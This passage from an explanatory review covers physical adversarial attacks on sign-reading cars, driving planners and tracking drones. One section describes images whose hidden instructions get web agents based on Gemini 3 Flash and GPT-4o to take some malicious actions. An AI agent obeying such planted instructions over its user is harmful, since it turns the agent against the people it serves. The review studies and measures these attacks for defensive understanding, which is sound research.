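| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. FTE had the best published record and had previously worked against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in every run of these tests.

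The other two combinations succeeded in every run, and both hid the stop sign from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. One of them was RP2, the attack with the lowest published transfer rate. The overall rate of 6.67% understates the risk to that car, because its stop-sign recognition failed against two different printed patterns.

Three runs give only a rough estimate for any one combination. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about one test out of 20. The 84 failed runs are much better evidence that these attacks rarely transfer under these conditions. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four.

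### How a car remembers a sign

The researchers then looked for features of the cars that could explain the failures. They parked each car, placed a sign in view for one or three seconds, and took it away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still retained the sign in every run. Object-tracking software typically keeps a lost object for at most three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

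This memory affects hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds with probability p at each. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed every time, because the car will remember a single correct detection. The probability of this is

pⁿ

To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs only one success. The probability of at least one is

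1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success at each chance | Hiding a sign, n = 10 | Making a sign appear, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |

An attack that fools the detector 90% of the time is therefore less likely to hide a sign than one that works 10% of the time is to create one. Successive views of a sign look alike, so real frames are not independent. If all ten chances succeeded or failed together, both probabilities would equal p, so the true gap lies between zero and the gap calculated for independent frames.

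The number of chances also depends on the car's speed. Covering 50 m takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to register a sign and p is 0.9, the formula gives a hiding attack about a 9% chance of success at 5 mph and a two-thirds chance at 30 mph. The slow test may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

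Memory also can't explain all the results, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Some patterns may have failed because they did not transfer to the cars' detectors.

### Measuring success over the whole approach

Researchers usually measure an attack on road signs by averaging its success over many frames. Suppose an attack never works in the far half of a car's approach and always works in the near half. Its average success is 50%, whether it hides a real sign or creates a false one. But if the car stores the signs it detects, the hiding attack would fail every time, because the car would already have detected the real sign in the far half. The attack that creates a false sign would succeed every time, because the car would detect that sign in the near half.

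Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that take memory into account. Let d be the distance at which the detector normally begins to recognise the sign, v the car's speed and t the time needed to memorise a detection. The car then has d/(vt) chances. If the researchers divide the approach into n stretches and measure success rates f₁ to fₙ, the measures are

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding

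SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for appearing

Πᵢ is the product over all the stretches, and the exponent is the number of chances in each stretch. When the success rates are equal, the appearing score can never be lower than the hiding score.

The researchers applied the hiding measure to white-box attacks on stop signs, which they printed and filmed outdoors from up to 30 m away.

| Attack | Average over all distances | Weakest 5 m stretch | SysHA |
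|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 m but often failed closer to the sign. Full knowledge of the model does not help an attacker much if the car can still read the sign within one range of distances. SIB had no such weak range and kept about half of its success.

The scores depend on the car's assumed speed and how long it is assumed to take to memorise a sign. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a score of about 15% if memorising takes one second and about 2% if it takes half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of 0.05 to 1 second, because their experiments had shown only that one second was enough to memorise a sign.

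The new measures can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. In white-box tests, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version, but with memory included it scored 45.1% and the appearing version scored 87.6%. On six detectors that the attacker had not used, the hiding version scored 12.4% and the appearing version 64.2%.

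A defence against attacks that hide a sign needs to restore only one detection, while a defence against false signs has to stop all of them. The outcome of an attack that changes one sign into another depends on whether the system replaces an earlier reading with a later one, which the researchers did not test.

### False signs on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested appearance attacks on cars from two leading brands. The two teams share members, so the studies are not fully independent.

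The DiffSign attack uses an image generator to make a picture that resembles a logo or street art but that a detector classifies as a road sign. The researchers printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and drove each car past them ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures contained a real sign.

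This result fits the predicted asymmetry, although the attacks and conditions differed from those in the hiding tests. It shows only that the sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where DiffSign's false stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials, while earlier attacks that make false signs appear never did.

The detector recognised the earlier patterns only at short range. In an outdoor test, SIB worked from about 15 m, while DiffSign worked from 30 m. The formula for appearing attacks counts a single detection as success, but a false stop sign can make a car brake only if the car detects it early enough to react.

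### When an agent reads an instruction but does not follow it

A car that memorises a sign displays it by a fixed rule, but a web agent has no such rule for text it reads on a page. It may therefore read an attacker's instruction and not follow it. Zhao and colleagues measured reading and following separately, using their images containing instructions that become readable when the image is shrunk. They placed these images on web pages alongside ordinary controls and elements the attacker controlled.

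| | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed the hidden instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Agent took a malicious action | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

The images greatly increased how often the agents noticed the instructions but barely changed what they did. In 300 test cases, malicious actions rose by five cases for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, which could be due to chance. Even when they noticed the instruction, Gemini acted on it only about 6% of the time and GPT-4o about 12%.

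In the car tests, the barrier was that the detector had repeated chances to perceive correctly, and the attack had to fool it every time. In the web test, the barrier came after perception, because the agent had its own task and its response to the text depended on its training, the tools it could use and the state of the page. A different configuration could remove much of that barrier, as in the Gemini CLI case, where the software approved tool calls without asking the user.

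A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who reaches many users. If an image really adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a malicious action, 50 independent visits give a 64% chance of at least one malicious action caused by the image. The formula is the same as for false signs, with visits in place of detection chances.

Attacks with openly readable text have had much higher success rates. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed written instructions in the surroundings of a ground vehicle with a camera and reports over 80% success, even when distance, lighting and text rotation changed. This rate is not directly comparable with the 4% for web agents, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. But the attacker in the vehicle study knew neither the user's question nor the vehicle's task, so such an attack can succeed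 without that knowledge.

### Emergency braking and human drivers

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after an attack fools a car's model. They connected OpenPilot to a driving simulator and altered the model's output directly, by amounts taken from earlier experiments with patches. One attack made the car ahead seem up to 38 m farther away. Another changed the car's intended curve by 3%, and a third combined the two.

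Without safeguards, all 360 runs under attack ended in an accident. OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop, so the attacks did not cause all 360 accidents.

Automatic emergency braking estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. If a car at 50 mph is 20 m behind one at 30 mph, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds. The simulated system starts to brake at 5.9 seconds and brakes fully below about 2.3 seconds, so it should brake fully here. If the attack adds 38 m to the distance, the estimate becomes 6.5 seconds and the system does not brake.

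The researchers therefore tested emergency braking with the altered data and with an independent sensor. They also simulated a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with the altered data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
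| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

An independent sensor prevented all the accidents caused by false distances, but about half of the steering attacks still succeeded with every safeguard in place, because a car can leave its lane before anyone reacts. A simulated driver who responded in one second prevented 77.5% of the steering accidents without any other safeguard.

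Against the combined attack, the driver did better alone than with the other safeguards. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. But in their tests, the driver and the limits on commands prevented only 38% of accidents even without emergency braking, so the limits may have blocked some of the driver's corrections.

These results apply only to attacks that have already changed the model's output. They do not show how often a printed patch would change it on a road. The simulated driver also followed fixed rules.

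### Adding radar to the camera

Many cars combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which combines raw or lightly processed data, from late fusion, which compares the objects each sensor detected separately. It reviews 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and finds that most targeted a single sensor and that real-world testing was limited.

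A second sensor offers little protection if the software mainly relies on the first. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five fusion models on recorded driving data, with the camera images blurred or distorted and the radar data left intact. With strong vertical motion blur, the two object detectors lost about 25% of their average precision. The weakest setting of the same blur increased the distance error of the worst-affected depth model by 251%.

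Attacks on the radar did far less damage. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' precision by less than 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that match them. Radar can refine the position of a car the camera has detected, but it contributes little if the camera misses the car. The emergency brake in the OpenPilot simulation worked because it used an independent sensor and could stop the car regardless of the camera's output.

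The camera attacks in this study were general distortions, not optimised against the models. The tests measured only detections and distances, so they do not show whether a car would have crashed.

### Attack success and collisions

Some newer driving systems use one model to turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on four of these planners. On one recorded drive, the patch had a 100% attack success rate against all four. The collision rate rose most for two of the planners, from 16.7% to 33.3%. These percentages would fit a test of 12 scenes in which collisions rose from two to four.

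A patch with a random texture also scored 100% against one planner without changing the planner's collision rate. The success measure therefore counted changes that did not depend on the attacker's design and did not cause a crash.

Recorded drives are also limited because the car's decisions cannot change what the camera films next. *AD²* (2026) notes that in real driving each output affects later inputs, so errors can build up, and that few researchers have tested complete driving systems under these conditions. This feedback could also help a car recover, for instance if braking gives the detector more time to find an object it missed.

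### A drone that follows the wrong target

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit the feedback in a drone's tracking system. Some camera drones follow a person by keeping the tracker's box around that person the same size in the picture. If the box shrinks, as it would when the person moves away, the software flies the drone closer. The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas that make the tracker shrink its box to a small part of the pattern, so the drone flies closer.

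Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the tracker locks onto an area half the height of the original box, a drone that started at 12 m stops at 6 m. To bring the drone even closer, the pattern has to make the box shrink further as the drone approaches and its camera picks up finer detail.

The researchers first tested this on tracking models whose weights they knew, carrying a drone by hand towards the umbrella to imitate its flight. Patterns with the progressive design brought the drone within 0.5 m of the umbrella from all seven starting distances, while patterns without it never did.

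They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing their tracking models.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 60% of flights and 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

The researchers chose 9 m because a net gun can reach a drone at that distance, and they used one to capture a Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration. Only one of their printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, so transfer was as unreliable as in the car tests. But when a pattern did transfer, the rest of the system increased its effect. The drone's controller keeps responding to the latest bounding box, and each error brings the camera closer to the pattern. In a car, by contrast, a correct detection stays in memory and defeats a hiding attack.

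The Mini 4 Pro approached but never crashed. Xie and colleagues suspect it checks its tracking state in ways the two lighter drones do not.
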